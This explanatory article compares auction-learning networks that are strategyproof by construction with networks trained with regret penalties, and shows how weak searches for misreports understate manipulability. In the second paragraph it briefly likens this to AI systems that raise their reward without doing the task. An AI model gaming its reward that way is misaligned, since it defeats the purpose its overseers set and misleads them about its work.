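# Building incentive guarantees into learned objectives: hard constraints and soft penalties compared

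## What would it mean for a trained rule to leave no gain from lying?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for making decisions from information that only the participants hold. A mechanism turns participants' reports, such as bids in an auction or ballots in an election, into an outcome and payments, though elections usually involve no payments. Participants have their own interests, so they may lie. A mechanism is *strategyproof*, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC), when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many familiar rules lack this property, but majority voting between two candidates has it, because voting for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate.

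Since 2017 researchers have used neural networks to search for new mechanisms. They adjust a network's parameters until the auction it computes earns high revenue from simulated bidders. This process doesn't by itself rule out gains from lying, and the designer can address them in two ways. One is to restrict the form of the network so that every setting of its parameters gives a strategyproof auction, which guarantees the property *by construction*. The other is to leave the form free and add a *penalty* to the training objective, a term that lowers the score when training detects gains from lying. People who train AI systems on a reward face a similar choice, because these systems may find ways to raise their reward without doing the task. Auctions are the better place to start, since researchers have measured both revenue and violations in them and have proved some of the guarantees.

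### One painting, two bidders

A bidder's *value* for an item is the most it would be willing to pay. Its *bid* is the value it reports, true or not. An auction uses the bids to compute an *allocation* (who gets what, possibly by lottery) and a *payment* for each bidder. A bidder's *utility* is the value of what it receives minus what it pays. An auction is *feasible* if it gives out each item at most once. With a lottery, this means the bidders' chances of getting any given item add up to at most one. An auction is *individually rational* if bidding truthfully never leaves a bidder worse off than staying out.

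Suppose Anna values a painting at 8 and Ben values it at 5. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If both tell the truth, Anna wins, pays 8 for something worth 8 to her, and earns nothing. Had she bid 5.01 she would still have won, and kept 2.99. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Anna then bids 8, pays 5 and earns 3. With Ben's bid fixed at 5, her options look like this:

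| Anna's bid | Her utility, first-price | Her utility, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 (the truth) | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | −2 | 3 |

No bid in the right-hand column gives Anna a better result than bidding truthfully. Ben cannot gain by lying either, because to win he would have to outbid Anna and pay 8 for a painting he values at 5. This holds in second-price auctions generally, because a bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays. Anna's price is Ben's bid, so by bidding 8 she buys whenever the price is below 8, which is what she wants even if Ben is lying.

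*Regret* puts a number on the temptation. Write v for a bidder's true value, r for its report and o for the reports of everyone else. Let x(r, o) be its chance of getting the item and p(r, o) its payment. Then:

U(v, r, o) = v · x(r, o) − p(r, o)

Regret(v, o) = [the maximum over all reports r of U(v, r, o)] − U(v, v, o)

With several items, v · x becomes a sum over the items if bidders have *additive* values, meaning they value a bundle at the total of its parts. Anna's regret in the first-price auction is 3, the limit her gain approaches as she bids closer and closer to 5. Ben's regret there is 0, because no lie helps him at these values. This is little evidence that the auction is strategyproof, which requires zero regret for every bidder at every combination of values.

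Researchers who train networks usually report average regret over randomly generated values. Regret is never negative, so if the average is exactly zero, regret is zero almost everywhere. A small positive average still allows large gains from lying in rare cases. For example, an average of 0.001 could come from a gain of 1 in one case out of a thousand and no gain in the rest.

### From one item to several

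A bidder who understands a first-price auction won't bid 8 for an item worth 8, so the seller in the second-price auction could not have counted on earning 3 more by switching to a first-price one. In any auction, bidders follow some plan for turning their values into bids, and the seller could instead ask for the values and apply the plan for them. Take two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half its value, provided the other does the same. If the seller collects the values, halves them and then runs the first-price auction, the winner and payments are the same, and neither bidder expects to gain from lying. This is the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson used in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) to restrict his search for the best auction to truthful ones without losing revenue. The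 halved bids bring in 1/3 on average, the same as a second-price auction earns from these two bidders.

Myerson then wrote the seller's problem as maximising expected revenue under separate constraints for feasibility, individual rationality and truthfulness, and solved it for one item and bidders with independent values. (Truthfulness in that paper means that honesty is a bidder's best choice on average when the others are honest too, which is weaker than strategyproofness.) The solution can include a reserve price, a floor below which the seller keeps the item. *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the two bidders with values between 0 and 1, adding a reserve of 1/2 to the second-price auction. A quarter of the time neither bidder reaches the reserve and the seller earns nothing. Half the time exactly one does, and pays 1/2.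 In the remaining quarter both do, and the winner pays the lower of the two values, on average 2/3. Expected revenue is therefore 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, up from 1/3 without the reserve, and no other auction does better in this setting. The auction is still strategyproof, because the reserve works like an extra bid that Anna cannot change.

No comparable theory exists for selling several items, and Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, gives two reasons. First, the seller can use a bidder's report about one item to set terms for another, through bundle discounts and lotteries, and this can earn more than selling each item separately. Second, bidders compete, so allocating an item to one means giving up revenue from another.

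Progress on exact solutions has been slow. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) identifies only one earlier closed-form optimum for a non-trivial case with several bidders and several items, published by Andrew Yao in 2017. In *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) give an explicit strategyproof optimum for any number of bidders and items when each value is drawn independently from the same distribution over two levels. When the number of levels may grow, they prove that finding the exact optimum is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to notoriously difficult puzzles), even with one bidder, and even with two items. They also note that in multi-item auctions strategyproofness can bring in strictly less revenue than Myerson's weaker condition, so requiring honesty to be optimal whatever the other bidders do may reduce revenue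 even when no network is involved.

*Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026), from November 2026, gave the first solution for a case with several bidders, several items and independent values from one continuous range. It covers two bidders and two items with values spread evenly between c and c + 1, where c is at least 91/15 (about 6.07). The optimum is still unknown for values between 0 and 1, the most obvious case. Selling the two items separately by Myerson's method would earn 2 × 5/12, or about 0.833, there. Okada and Mikami put the revenue of the best reported strategyproof auction at about 0.876 and the best computed upper bound at 0.892.

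Brute force works for small problems. If each value can take only a few levels, the best auction is the solution of a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints, but that program can be very large. With two bidders, three items and five levels, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations of values. Each combination requires six allocation probabilities, two payments and constraints that rule out 124 possible lies per bidder, for a total of about 125,000 unknowns and 3.9 million constraints. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in the research paper that the 2021 article summarises, report that this program took 69 hours to solve, while their neural network found a low-regret auction for the same setting in just over nine.

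Such a network takes bids as input and returns allocations and payments. Training generates random values, feeds them in as if everyone were honest, and adjusts the parameters to raise the payments. If training does nothing else, every winner ends up paying its full bid, and Anna pays 8 each time. The real Anna would not bid 8 under that rule, so the auction would not collect the revenue calculated in training. The training objective therefore has to account for lies that never occur in the training data.

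### Built in or penalised, one constraint at a time

Dütting and colleagues offer a network for each of the two routes. RochetNet, which handles a single bidder, is truthful by construction. Its parameters describe a *menu*, a list of outcomes with prices, and the bidder receives the entry that is best according to its report. The report doesn't change the menu, and a truthful report already gets the bidder the best entry, so the bidder can't gain by lying, whatever the parameters are. Training can therefore optimize for revenue alone. Anna also faced a menu in the second-price auction: nothing for 0, or the painting for 5.

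RegretNet, which handles several bidders, uses a penalty. During training, an inner search looks for profitable lies, and the objective penalizes the auction rule for any it finds. The trained auction is only approximately strategyproof.

A designer can choose separately for each constraint whether to build it into the network or penalise violations. RegretNet penalises violations of only one constraint, so "penalty network" is an incomplete description of it.

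The network's design guarantees feasibility, meaning that the bidders' chances of getting an item never add up to more than 100%, whatever its parameters. For each item, the network produces a raw score for every bidder and one for "nobody". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive chances that sum to 100%. For example, scores of 2 for Anna, 1 for Ben and 0 for nobody become chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

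A similar calculation guarantees individual rationality. The network outputs a fraction f between 0 and 1 instead of a payment, and the bidder pays that fraction of the reported value of what it gets. If Anna truthfully bids 8, has a 90% chance of getting the painting and faces a fraction of 0.6, she pays 0.6 × 0.9 × 8 = 4.32 on average and keeps 2.88. A truthful bidder with value v and probability x of winning keeps (1 − f) · v · x on average, which is never negative. The guarantee covers only truthful bidders, so someone who bids 20 for a painting worth 8 can still lose money.

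Neither device reduces the incentive to lie. If f is 1 and the highest bidder gets the item, RegretNet's architecture reproduces a first-price auction as closely as softmax allows. That auction is feasible and individually rational, but it still leaves Anna with her regret of 3. Only the penalty can push the network away from it.

Feasibility and individual rationality can each be enforced for one set of bids at a time, with a final arithmetic step on the outputs. Truthfulness, or strategyproofness, is harder to enforce because it ties the outcome at one bid to the outcomes at all the other bids the same person might have made. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned mechanisms, call this the dominant technical obstacle in the field. For a single item, the allocation rules that can be made truthful are those in which a higher bid never lowers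 the chance of winning. With several items and several bidders, the conditions are much harder to write into a network.

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) reverses this split. Each bidder receives the best entry from a menu that may depend on the others' bids but never on that bidder's own, so truthfulness is built into the mechanism's form. Feasibility becomes the difficult constraint, because Anna's and Ben's best entries may both contain the same painting. Training penalises such collisions, and a repair step afterwards changes prices until none remain.

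The training objective in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) combines an economic goal with weighted penalties for regret and unfairness, plus an optional soft limit on the range of revenue. The paper warns in its appendix against calling a solution DSIC based on its revenue. The warning is right, because each requirement added to the sum makes it easier for a good score on one to offset a violation of another.

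Whether to guarantee a given constraint by building it into the rule or to penalise violations during training depends largely on what the designer loses by building it in, and on what anyone can know about a rule trained with penalties instead.

Restricting the class of rules can introduce *approximation error*, because the permitted class may not contain the best rule or anything close to it. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, described the ideal architecture as perfectly strategyproof, able to handle several bidders and items, and rich enough to represent the optimal auction. They wrote that none existed at the time. Their network used affine maximizers, which are strategyproof auctions that pick the outcome with the highest weighted and shifted total value and set payments to match. This family does not always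 include the optimal auction. Wang and colleagues present GemNet, including its repair step, as the first to meet all three requirements. The optimal auction that Okada and Mikami found is an affine maximizer, however, so restricting the design to that family would have lost no revenue in their setting.

With a penalty, it is hard to tell whether any gain from lying remains, because training can penalize only the lies its search finds. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (2026) warns that when the search misses the most profitable lie, the regret estimate can fall substantially below the true value. The revenue figures then become doubtful too, because they assume truthful bids from people who could have gained by lying. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) computed certified upper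 limits on what any strategyproof auction can earn and found that RegretNet's reported revenue can exceed them. They attribute the excess to RegretNet's incentive violations.

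## How does a penalty push a network towards truthful bidding?

RegretNet's training alternates between two optimisations. One changes a bidder's report, while the auction stays fixed, to find a lie that pays. The other changes the auction so that it earns more and so that those lies pay less. Dütting and colleagues repeat these steps up to 400,000 times:

1. Take 128 value profiles from a training set of 640,000. A profile lists every bidder's value for every item.
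2. For each bidder in each profile, start from a false report and improve it in 25 small steps, while the other bidders stay truthful.
3. Run the auction on the true values to get the revenue, and on each false report to get the bidder's gain from it. The average gain is the estimated regret.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to lower a loss that combines revenue and estimated regret.
5. After every 100 batches, raise the weight on each bidder's regret in proportion to the regret that remains.

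### Searching for a lie

A neural network is differentiable, so a computer can work out how a small change in any number inside it would change the output. Training normally uses this to adjust the parameters. Step 2 uses it to adjust an input, the bidder's report r, in the direction that raises the bidder's utility:

r ← r + (step size) × ∂U(v, r, o)/∂r

The true value v stays fixed. With ten items, r is a list of ten numbers and they all move at once.

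Suppose the network currently computes a softened first-price auction, in which softmax is applied to twice each bid and the winner pays its own bid. Anna's value is 8 and Ben bids 5. If Anna bids r, she wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2(r − 5))), and her utility is (8 − r) times that probability. Bidding truthfully earns her 0. If the search for a better bid starts at 7 and takes 25 steps, each 0.1 times the slope of her utility, it ends at about 5.7, where she gains 1.84. Her best bid, 5.65, gains 1.85.

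If the search starts at 1, Anna has almost no chance of winning and her utility barely changes with her bid. After 25 steps the report has risen only to 1.01 and the estimated regret is 0.002, although the auction is the same and its true regret is still 1.85.

Dütting and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the steps and would leave this flat stretch sooner, but it can still stop at a minor peak. They also save each lie and resume from it on the next pass through the data. To evaluate a finished network, they search much harder, taking 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and keeping the best lie.

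### Making the lie pay less

The network can reduce regret by lowering what a bidder gains from a false bid or raising what she gains from a truthful one. When Anna bids 5.7, the auction already charges her the full bid, which is the most the architecture allows. It can still give that bid a smaller chance of winning, or charge her less when she bids 8. Either change tends to lower the revenue calculated in training, so the penalty has to outweigh the lost revenue.

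Write Rᵢ for bidder i's estimated regret, averaged over the batch. The loss is

Loss = −revenue + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Rᵢ²

Training minimises this objective, and revenue enters with a minus sign, so higher revenue lowers it. The multiplier λᵢ sets a penalty per unit of regret, and the squared term adds a penalty per unit that grows with regret at a rate set by ρ. A small increase in regret therefore raises the total penalty by λᵢ + ρRᵢ per unit, which is 2.5 when λᵢ = 2, ρ = 10 and regret is 0.05.

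Step 5 then replaces λᵢ with λᵢ + ρRᵢ, here 2.5. The new multiplier equals the rate at which the two terms together penalised additional regret, and the squared term again adds to it. The multiplier stops rising only when the search finds no regret. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimising under equality constraints. A finite weight can leave a violation in place if the violation adds more revenue than penalty. A very large weight from the beginning would also discourage violations, but Dütting and colleagues note that it can cause numerical trouble. They start ρ at 1 and raise it every two passes through the data, so training concentrates first on revenue and later on regret.

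How fast the penalty weights rise greatly affects the result. Someone has to choose five numbers for each auction size to set the schedule's starting values, increments and intervals. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, trained a network for five bidders and ten items on the schedule that Dütting and colleagues had used for one bidder and two items. It earned 4.77, compared with 6.75 under the schedule meant for that size. Its regret was also lower, at 0.0006 compared with 0.0047, but this doesn't make up for the lost revenue, because selling each item separately by Myerson's method earns about 6.72 with no regret.

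Researchers use a similar double loop, called adversarial training, to harden image classifiers. An inner search alters an image slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, and the classifier then trains on the altered image. Dütting and colleagues mention the resemblance in a footnote. A classifier should give the altered image the same label as the original, whereas an auction has to respond to bids and must only ensure that a bidder can't gain by bidding falsely. A bidder also seeks its own gain rather than the seller's loss, so a profitable lie may cost the seller a lot or nothing. Both methods depend on the search, because a network on which it performs badly scores as well as one with no profitable lies to find.

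### Average regret and the worst case

The loss includes only average regret, but strategyproofness requires zero regret at every profile. Dütting and colleagues note that even when average regret is exactly zero, regret can be positive on a set of profiles with probability zero. RegretNet has no such exceptions within the range of values that training covers if its average regret is exactly zero, because its outputs, and therefore its regret, change continuously with the bids. Positive regret at one profile would mean positive regret at nearby profiles too, which would raise the average above zero.

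Average regret stays above zero in trained networks, so a bidder could still gain a lot by misreporting in rare cases. The share of cases with regret above t is at most the average regret divided by t. This limit may reassure a seller who faces new bidders in each auction. It is less reassuring if a regular bidder's values fall where regret is high, because that bidder can gain repeatedly.

Regret, however, measures how much a bidder could gain by lying if they knew everyone else's bids. A bidder who must choose a lie without knowing those bids can expect to gain at most the regret averaged over them, and usually less.

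A separate worry is that the network does well on its training profiles and badly on new ones. Dütting and colleagues prove a bound on this for a sample of L profiles and n bidders, with values scaled so that no bundle is worth more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every auction the architecture can represent satisfies

average true regret ≤ average sample regret + 2Δ + C√(log(1/δ)/L)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the distribution of values. A similar inequality limits how far true revenue can fall below sample revenue. The bound has to hold for every auction at once, because training picks its auction after seeing the sample. Δ is the price of that choice, and it grows with the flexibility of the network. For additive bidders and m items, with H hidden layers of K nodes, d parameters in all and parameters whose absolute values sum to at most W, Δ is at most of the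 order of

√(H · d · log(L · W · max{K, mn}) / L)

Ignoring the logarithm, four times as many profiles halve it.

The bound shows that enough data is sufficient, but it is of little use for the networks that Dütting and colleagues trained. Their network for two bidders and two items has two parts, each with two hidden layers of 100 nodes, for a total of about 22,000 parameters. With 640,000 profiles, the last formula gives about 1.1 even if W is only 1, and no bidder can gain more than 1 on this scale. Unless the constant omitted from the formula is small, the bound therefore guarantees nothing here. The results on the 10,000 test profiles held out from training are better evidence about the averages.

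The theorem also assumes that the search finds the exact best lie for every bidder in every sampled profile. It allows for an unrepresentative sample of profiles, but not for a search that gets stuck on a worse lie, as Anna's did at 1.

In an appendix, Dütting and colleagues replace the exact maximum gain from lying with the largest gain among Q randomly chosen lies and prove a second bound. It assumes that a small change in a bid has only a limited effect on the outcome. For additive bidders, the bound includes an extra error that shrinks roughly like (1/Q)^(1/m), where m is the number of items. Halving that error takes twice as many lies with one item and 1,024 times as many with ten.

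An exhaustive search has the same problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of items. With 1,000 possible bids per item, a bidder for ten items has 10³⁰ reports to try. Dütting and colleagues trained some networks with 100 random lies per profile instead. With one or two bidders and two items, the results were about as good as with gradient ascent and took a quarter of the time, but regret was higher in the ten-item auctions.

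### What the first networks learned

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on five cases with a single bidder and two items, where the optimal auction was already known from theory. In each case, the network's revenue came within about 1% of the optimum, with average regret below 0.001. Its rule for allocating the items also closely matched the optimal one, though with smoother boundaries. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it earned 0.554, slightly more than the optimum of 0.550. No strategyproof auction can earn more than the optimum, and Dütting and colleagues attribute the excess to the remaining regret.

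For two bidders and two items with values between 0 and 1, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.878, while the best auction from the two strategyproof families it was compared with earned 0.862. The RegretNet paper argued that such a small regret was unlikely to explain the difference, since regret had added only about 0.004 to revenue in the single-bidder case. According to Okada and Mikami, the best strategyproof auction reported since then earns about 0.876, so that judgement has held up fairly well.

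The larger auctions had no known optimum. The comparison was with two exactly truthful methods, which apply Myerson's auction to each item separately or to all the items as one bundle:

| Setting | RegretNet revenue | RegretNet average regret | Items sold separately | Items sold as a bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.541 | below 0.002 | 5.310 | 5.009 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 6.778 | below 0.005 | 6.716 | 5.453 |

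With five bidders, the learned auction earns less than 1% more than separate sales. Its revenue is also calculated assuming that bidders are honest, whereas separate sales ensure honesty, so the three-bidder result is more convincing. Training took less than 13 hours even at these sizes.

With two bidders and three items, the linear program earned more revenue than RegretNet (1.53 against 1.291) but satisfied the constraints less well. The test had to round each real value to the nearest of the program's five levels. As a result, its regret averaged 0.019 and its violations of individual rationality averaged 0.027, so some honest bidders paid more than their items were worth to them. RegretNet had regret below 0.001, and its design rules out such losses. The linear program also took 69 hours, against about nine for RegretNet. A finer grid would have helped the linear program, but Dütting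 and colleagues could not finish one within a week of computing.

RegretNet is still used as a baseline. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trains it for 20,000 steps with a maximum tolerated regret of 0.0001, and suggests that auctions with three or more bidders may need much more training.

### A second network that does the lying

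Rahme and colleagues' ALGnet replaces the inner search with a second neural network, the misreporter, which takes the true values as input and returns a lie for each bidder. RegretNet runs a new search for every profile, although the best lies tend to be similar for similar profiles. The misreporter can apply what it learns from one profile to others. Training updates the misreporter several times for each update of the auction network, and often resets it in the early stages.

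This makes training a game between the auction network and the misreporter, similar to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Unlike that game, this one isn't zero-sum, because the misreporter maximises the bidders' utility while the auction network is trained to raise revenue as well as reduce regret.

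ALGnet also does away with the multipliers and their schedule. Its loss depends only on total revenue P and total estimated regret R:

Loss = −(√P − √R) + R

The square roots come from a result attributed to Noam Nisan. If an auction with one bidder has expected revenue P and regret R, some strategyproof auction earns (√P − √R)². The result guarantees about 0.75 for an auction with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02, and about 0.81 for one with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01, so the second auction is better. It is an open problem whether the result extends to several bidders, but Rahme and colleagues use the formula in that case because it works well in practice.

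Leaving aside the final R, which was added to speed up training, a unit of regret in the formula counts as much as √(P/R) units of revenue. When revenue is 1, this weight is 10 at a regret of 0.01 and 100 at a regret of 0.0001. The weight rises automatically as regret falls, whereas RegretNet needed a hand-set schedule to raise it. ALGnet's revenue was 5.562 against RegretNet's 5.541 with three bidders and ten items, and 6.781 against 6.778 with five bidders. Both differences are smaller than the variation between ALGnet's training runs, so the gain is mainly in easier tuning.

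### A budget for regret

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) made two independent changes. The first was a new network, RegretFormer, which uses attention layers, the components that language models use to relate words to one another. In RegretFormer, these layers relate each bid to the other bids for the same item and to the same bidder's other bids. The order of the bidders makes no difference, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes.

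The other change is to the loss. The designer specifies a regret budget B, a share of revenue, and training looks for the highest revenue within it. The loss is −revenue + γ × (total regret), and after each step the weight changes by

γ ← max(0, γ + 0.5 × [log(regret/revenue) − log B])

With a budget of 0.001 and revenue of 5, the limit on total regret is 0.005. γ rises by about 0.35 if the estimated regret is twice that limit and falls by the same amount if it is half. RegretNet's multipliers never fall. The budget starts at 0.01 and tightens over the first two-thirds of training. A strict limit at the start can trap the network in a rule with no regret and little revenue, since even an auction that never sells anything would meet any budget.

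With three bidders, ten items and a regret budget of 0.001, RegretFormer earned 6.12 and RegretNet, trained with the same loss, earned 5.59. Some of this revenue comes from the permitted regret. With two bidders and two items, RegretFormer earned 0.908, which exceeds Okada and Mikami's upper bound of 0.892 for any strategyproof auction. When the budget was 0.0001, the ten-item revenues fell to 5.75 for RegretFormer and 5.02 for RegretNet, and RegretNet earned less than selling each item separately by Myerson's method. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a classic, exactly truthful auction may be better where any violation is highly undesirable.

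The budget also limits only the regret that the search finds. Ivanov and colleagues used 50 search steps in training and 1,000 in validation. For RegretNet with three bidders, ten items and the stricter budget, estimated regret was 0.9 times the budget in training and 3.7 times the budget in validation. Even the longer search started from only one false report, whereas the earlier evaluation of RegretNet started from 1,000 false reports. You and colleagues have since measured considerably more regret in RegretFormer than the search found with RegretFormer's own settings.

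## How can we tell how manipulable a penalty-trained network still is?

A profitable lie shows that regret is at least as large as the lie's gain. In the softened first-price auction above, the search that started from a bid of 7 showed that Anna's regret was at least 1.84, while the search that started from 1 showed only that it was at least 0.002. Neither result gives an upper limit on her regret, because a bid that neither search tried might be better. An upper limit requires a proof that covers every bid she could make.

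Search gives a lower bound on regret, while proof gives an upper bound. Papers on auction networks have mostly reported the lower bound and called it regret. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the regret found by search never exceeds the true regret.

### The same networks under a harder search

You and colleagues tested four published networks again. Three of them are RegretNet, ALGnet and RegretFormer. The fourth, CITransNet, also takes in public information about the bidders and the items. The original papers had tested these networks with very different searches:

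| Network | Starting reports | Steps from each | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

You et al. first swapped the searches between networks, with three bidders and ten items. (Regret is in thousandths for the rest of this subsection.) ALGnet's measured regret was 1.56 with its own search but 4.78 with RegretNet's. RegretFormer's was 5.17 with its own search, 10.59 with RegretNet's and 144.02 with ALGnet's.

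ALGnet's search doesn't work best on every network. On RegretNet it found only 0.40, while RegretNet's own search found 1.62. Because a search that works well on one network can fail on another, agreeing to use the same search settings everywhere wouldn't solve the problem. Step size may explain the RegretFormer result. ALGnet's steps are a hundredth the size of the others, which would help if the most profitable lies sit on peaks so narrow that larger steps jump over them.

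Longer searches also find more regret. With 300 starting reports, ALGnet's measured regret rose from 0.14 after 100 steps to 1.56 after 300 and 4.63 after 1,000, then levelled off. The original test stopped at 300 steps, when measured regret was only about a third of its level at 1,000. However, the most thorough search took 217 hours with five bidders and ten items.

Levelling off is a good sign, but it can also happen because the search keeps getting stuck in the same places. You et al. therefore devised a check that needs no step size. For each item in turn, it tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids while keeping the bidder's reports on the other items truthful, and records the largest gain. With ten items this takes 10,000 reports per bidder, compared with 10³⁰ to try every combination. The bidder could actually make any of these reports, so true regret is at least as large as the largest gain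 found.

Any search that reports less than this bound has missed something. ALGnet's did: it reported 1.56, and the single-item bound was 2.17.

The bound can itself be far too low when a bidder wants many items and gains most by lying about several at once. You et al. also added up the best gains from lying about each item separately, which gave 6.28 for ALGnet. That sum is a rough guide rather than an upper or lower bound, because it can count overlapping gains twice and miss gains that require changing two bids together.

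The single-item lies are more useful as starting points for a search. The guided search of You and colleagues starts from each of them and from a report that combines them all. For ten items, this gives 11 starting reports, which were enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. RegretFormer needed 240 more, a third of them near the combined lie, a third near the truth and a third anywhere.

With two items, an exhaustive search is still possible, so the guided search can be checked against it. For ALGnet with two bidders, the exhaustive search found 0.72 and the guided search found 0.71. With five bidders, the exhaustive search took 86 hours and the guided search took nine minutes.

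The guided search gave these results for ten items:

| Network | Bidders | Regret in the original test | Regret in the guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| ALGnet | 3 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| RegretFormer | 3 | 5.17 | 365.80 |
| CITransNet (different value distribution) | 3 | 0.24 | 4.82 |
| RegretNet | 5 | 4.72 | 5.25 |
| ALGnet | 5 | 2.48 | 5.19 |

RegretNet's regret figure did not change with three bidders and rose by only about a tenth with five, because Dütting and colleagues had already tested it with by far the most thorough search of the four. ALGnet had looked slightly more truthful than RegretNet with three bidders, but the guided search found about three times as much regret in it. With five bidders, the two networks have about the same regret, although the original figures had put ALGnet well ahead.

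RegretFormer's regret rose about 71-fold, to 0.366. (The paper's text gives "over 40 times", but the figures in its table give 71.) That is about 6% of the auction's revenue of 6.18, while the training budget was meant to hold regret to 0.1%. You and colleagues conclude that RegretFormer probably earns its high revenue by giving up truthfulness, which undercuts its revenue advantage over RegretNet under the same nominal budget.

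In the auction with two bidders and two items, moving from the looser to the stricter of Ivanov and colleagues' two budgets cut regret from 0.59 to 0.04, as measured by RegretFormer's own search. The guided search found regret of 21.65 under the looser budget and 18.31 under the stricter one. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore in lies that RegretFormer's weak search could find. The stricter budget also reduced revenue from 0.902 to 0.862.

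For ten items nobody knows the true regret, so You and colleagues could compare the guided search's result only with that of a longer gradient search. In one of their runs, the longer search found a regret of 4.78 for ALGnet, slightly more than the guided search's 4.73. RegretNet's 1.62 is more believable now that two quite different searches agree on it, but it is still a lower bound, because both searches could have missed a more profitable misreport.

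### Revenue that no truthful auction could earn

A seller can sometimes prove that a network is manipulable without finding a lie that benefits a bidder. Jiang and colleagues compute upper bounds on the revenue of strategyproof auctions, such as the 0.892 for two bidders and two items. They start with the truthfulness constraints, one for each lie a bidder could tell at each valuation profile, and add them up with nonnegative weights. If the weights make the payments cancel, the sum gives an upper bound on the revenue of every auction that is feasible, individually rational and strategyproof. RegretNet is feasible and individually rational by design, so if its true expected revenue exceeds the bound, it cannot be strategyproof.

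A network that earns less than the revenue ceiling may still be manipulable. Jiang and colleagues trained RegretNet on the case that Yao solved, with two bidders and two items, where each value is either 3 or some higher number. When the higher number was 7, RegretNet earned 12.805, and the excess over the optimum of 12.740 reveals the violation. When it was 3.5, RegretNet earned 6.680, less than the optimum of 6.722, but the measured violation was almost the same, at about 0.0094 compared with 0.0095. RegretFormer under its stricter budget also earned less than the 0.892 ceiling, even though the guided search found regret.

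### Writing a network as a solvable problem

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) addresses the upper bound on regret. The method fixes one bidder's true values and everyone else's bids, then uses a solver to find the report that gives the bidder the highest utility. The regret at that profile is this highest utility minus the utility of reporting truthfully. Unlike gradient ascent, the solver also proves that no report does better.

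This requires writing the network as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the network is easy to write this way, because each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. The difficult part is the function then applied to z, which in the networks that Curry and colleagues use is a ReLU. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has a kink at zero.

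A switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, takes care of the kink. Let l and u be limits that z can never go below or above, worked out in advance, with l negative and u positive. The output x then has to satisfy four linear constraints:

x ≥ 0

x ≥ z

x ≤ u · δ

x ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

Suppose l is −3 and u is 5. If z is 2, setting the switch to 0 would require x to be at least 2 and at most 0, which is impossible, so the switch must be 1 and x must be 2. If z is −1, setting the switch to 1 would require x to be at least 0 and at most −1, which is also impossible, so the switch must be 0 and x must be 0. In both cases, the only value of x that satisfies the constraints is the ReLU's output.

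Once every switch has a value, the ReLU part of the problem is linear. But two layers of 128 units have 256 switches, and 2²⁵⁶ combinations are far too many to try, so the solver uses *branch and bound* to avoid most of them. It first allows the switches to take fractional values, which makes the problem easier and gives an answer that may be too high but never too low. It then splits the problem into cases by setting a switch to 0 or 1, and computes an upper bound for each case. It drops any case whose bound is no higher than the gain from a lie it has already found. When no cases are left, the best lie found is the best possible. If the solver runs out of time first, it still gives a valid but looser upper bound.

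Dütting and colleagues' original RegretNet doesn't fit this format, so Curry and colleagues had to change it. Softmax uses exponentials, which linear constraints can't express exactly. They replaced it with *sparsemax*, which subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the rest add up to 1. Scores of 2 for Anna, 1.5 for Ben and 0 for nobody become chances of 75%, 25% and 0%. The item still never goes to more than one bidder, so feasibility remains built in. Sparsemax is made of straight pieces, so the solver can handle it with linear constraints and some either-or conditions. Curry and colleagues also replaced the smooth curve that keeps RegretNet's payment fraction between 0 and 1 with a function made of straight pieces.

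The payment itself is harder to handle, because RegretNet charges a fraction of the reported value of what the bidder gets. This rule protects honest bidders from losses, but it makes the payment a product of the bid, the chance of winning and the fraction. When the solver looks for the best lie, it varies the bids, and the other two quantities change with them. Some solvers can still find a proven optimum for such a problem, but checking whether a bidder can gain by lying can then take much longer.

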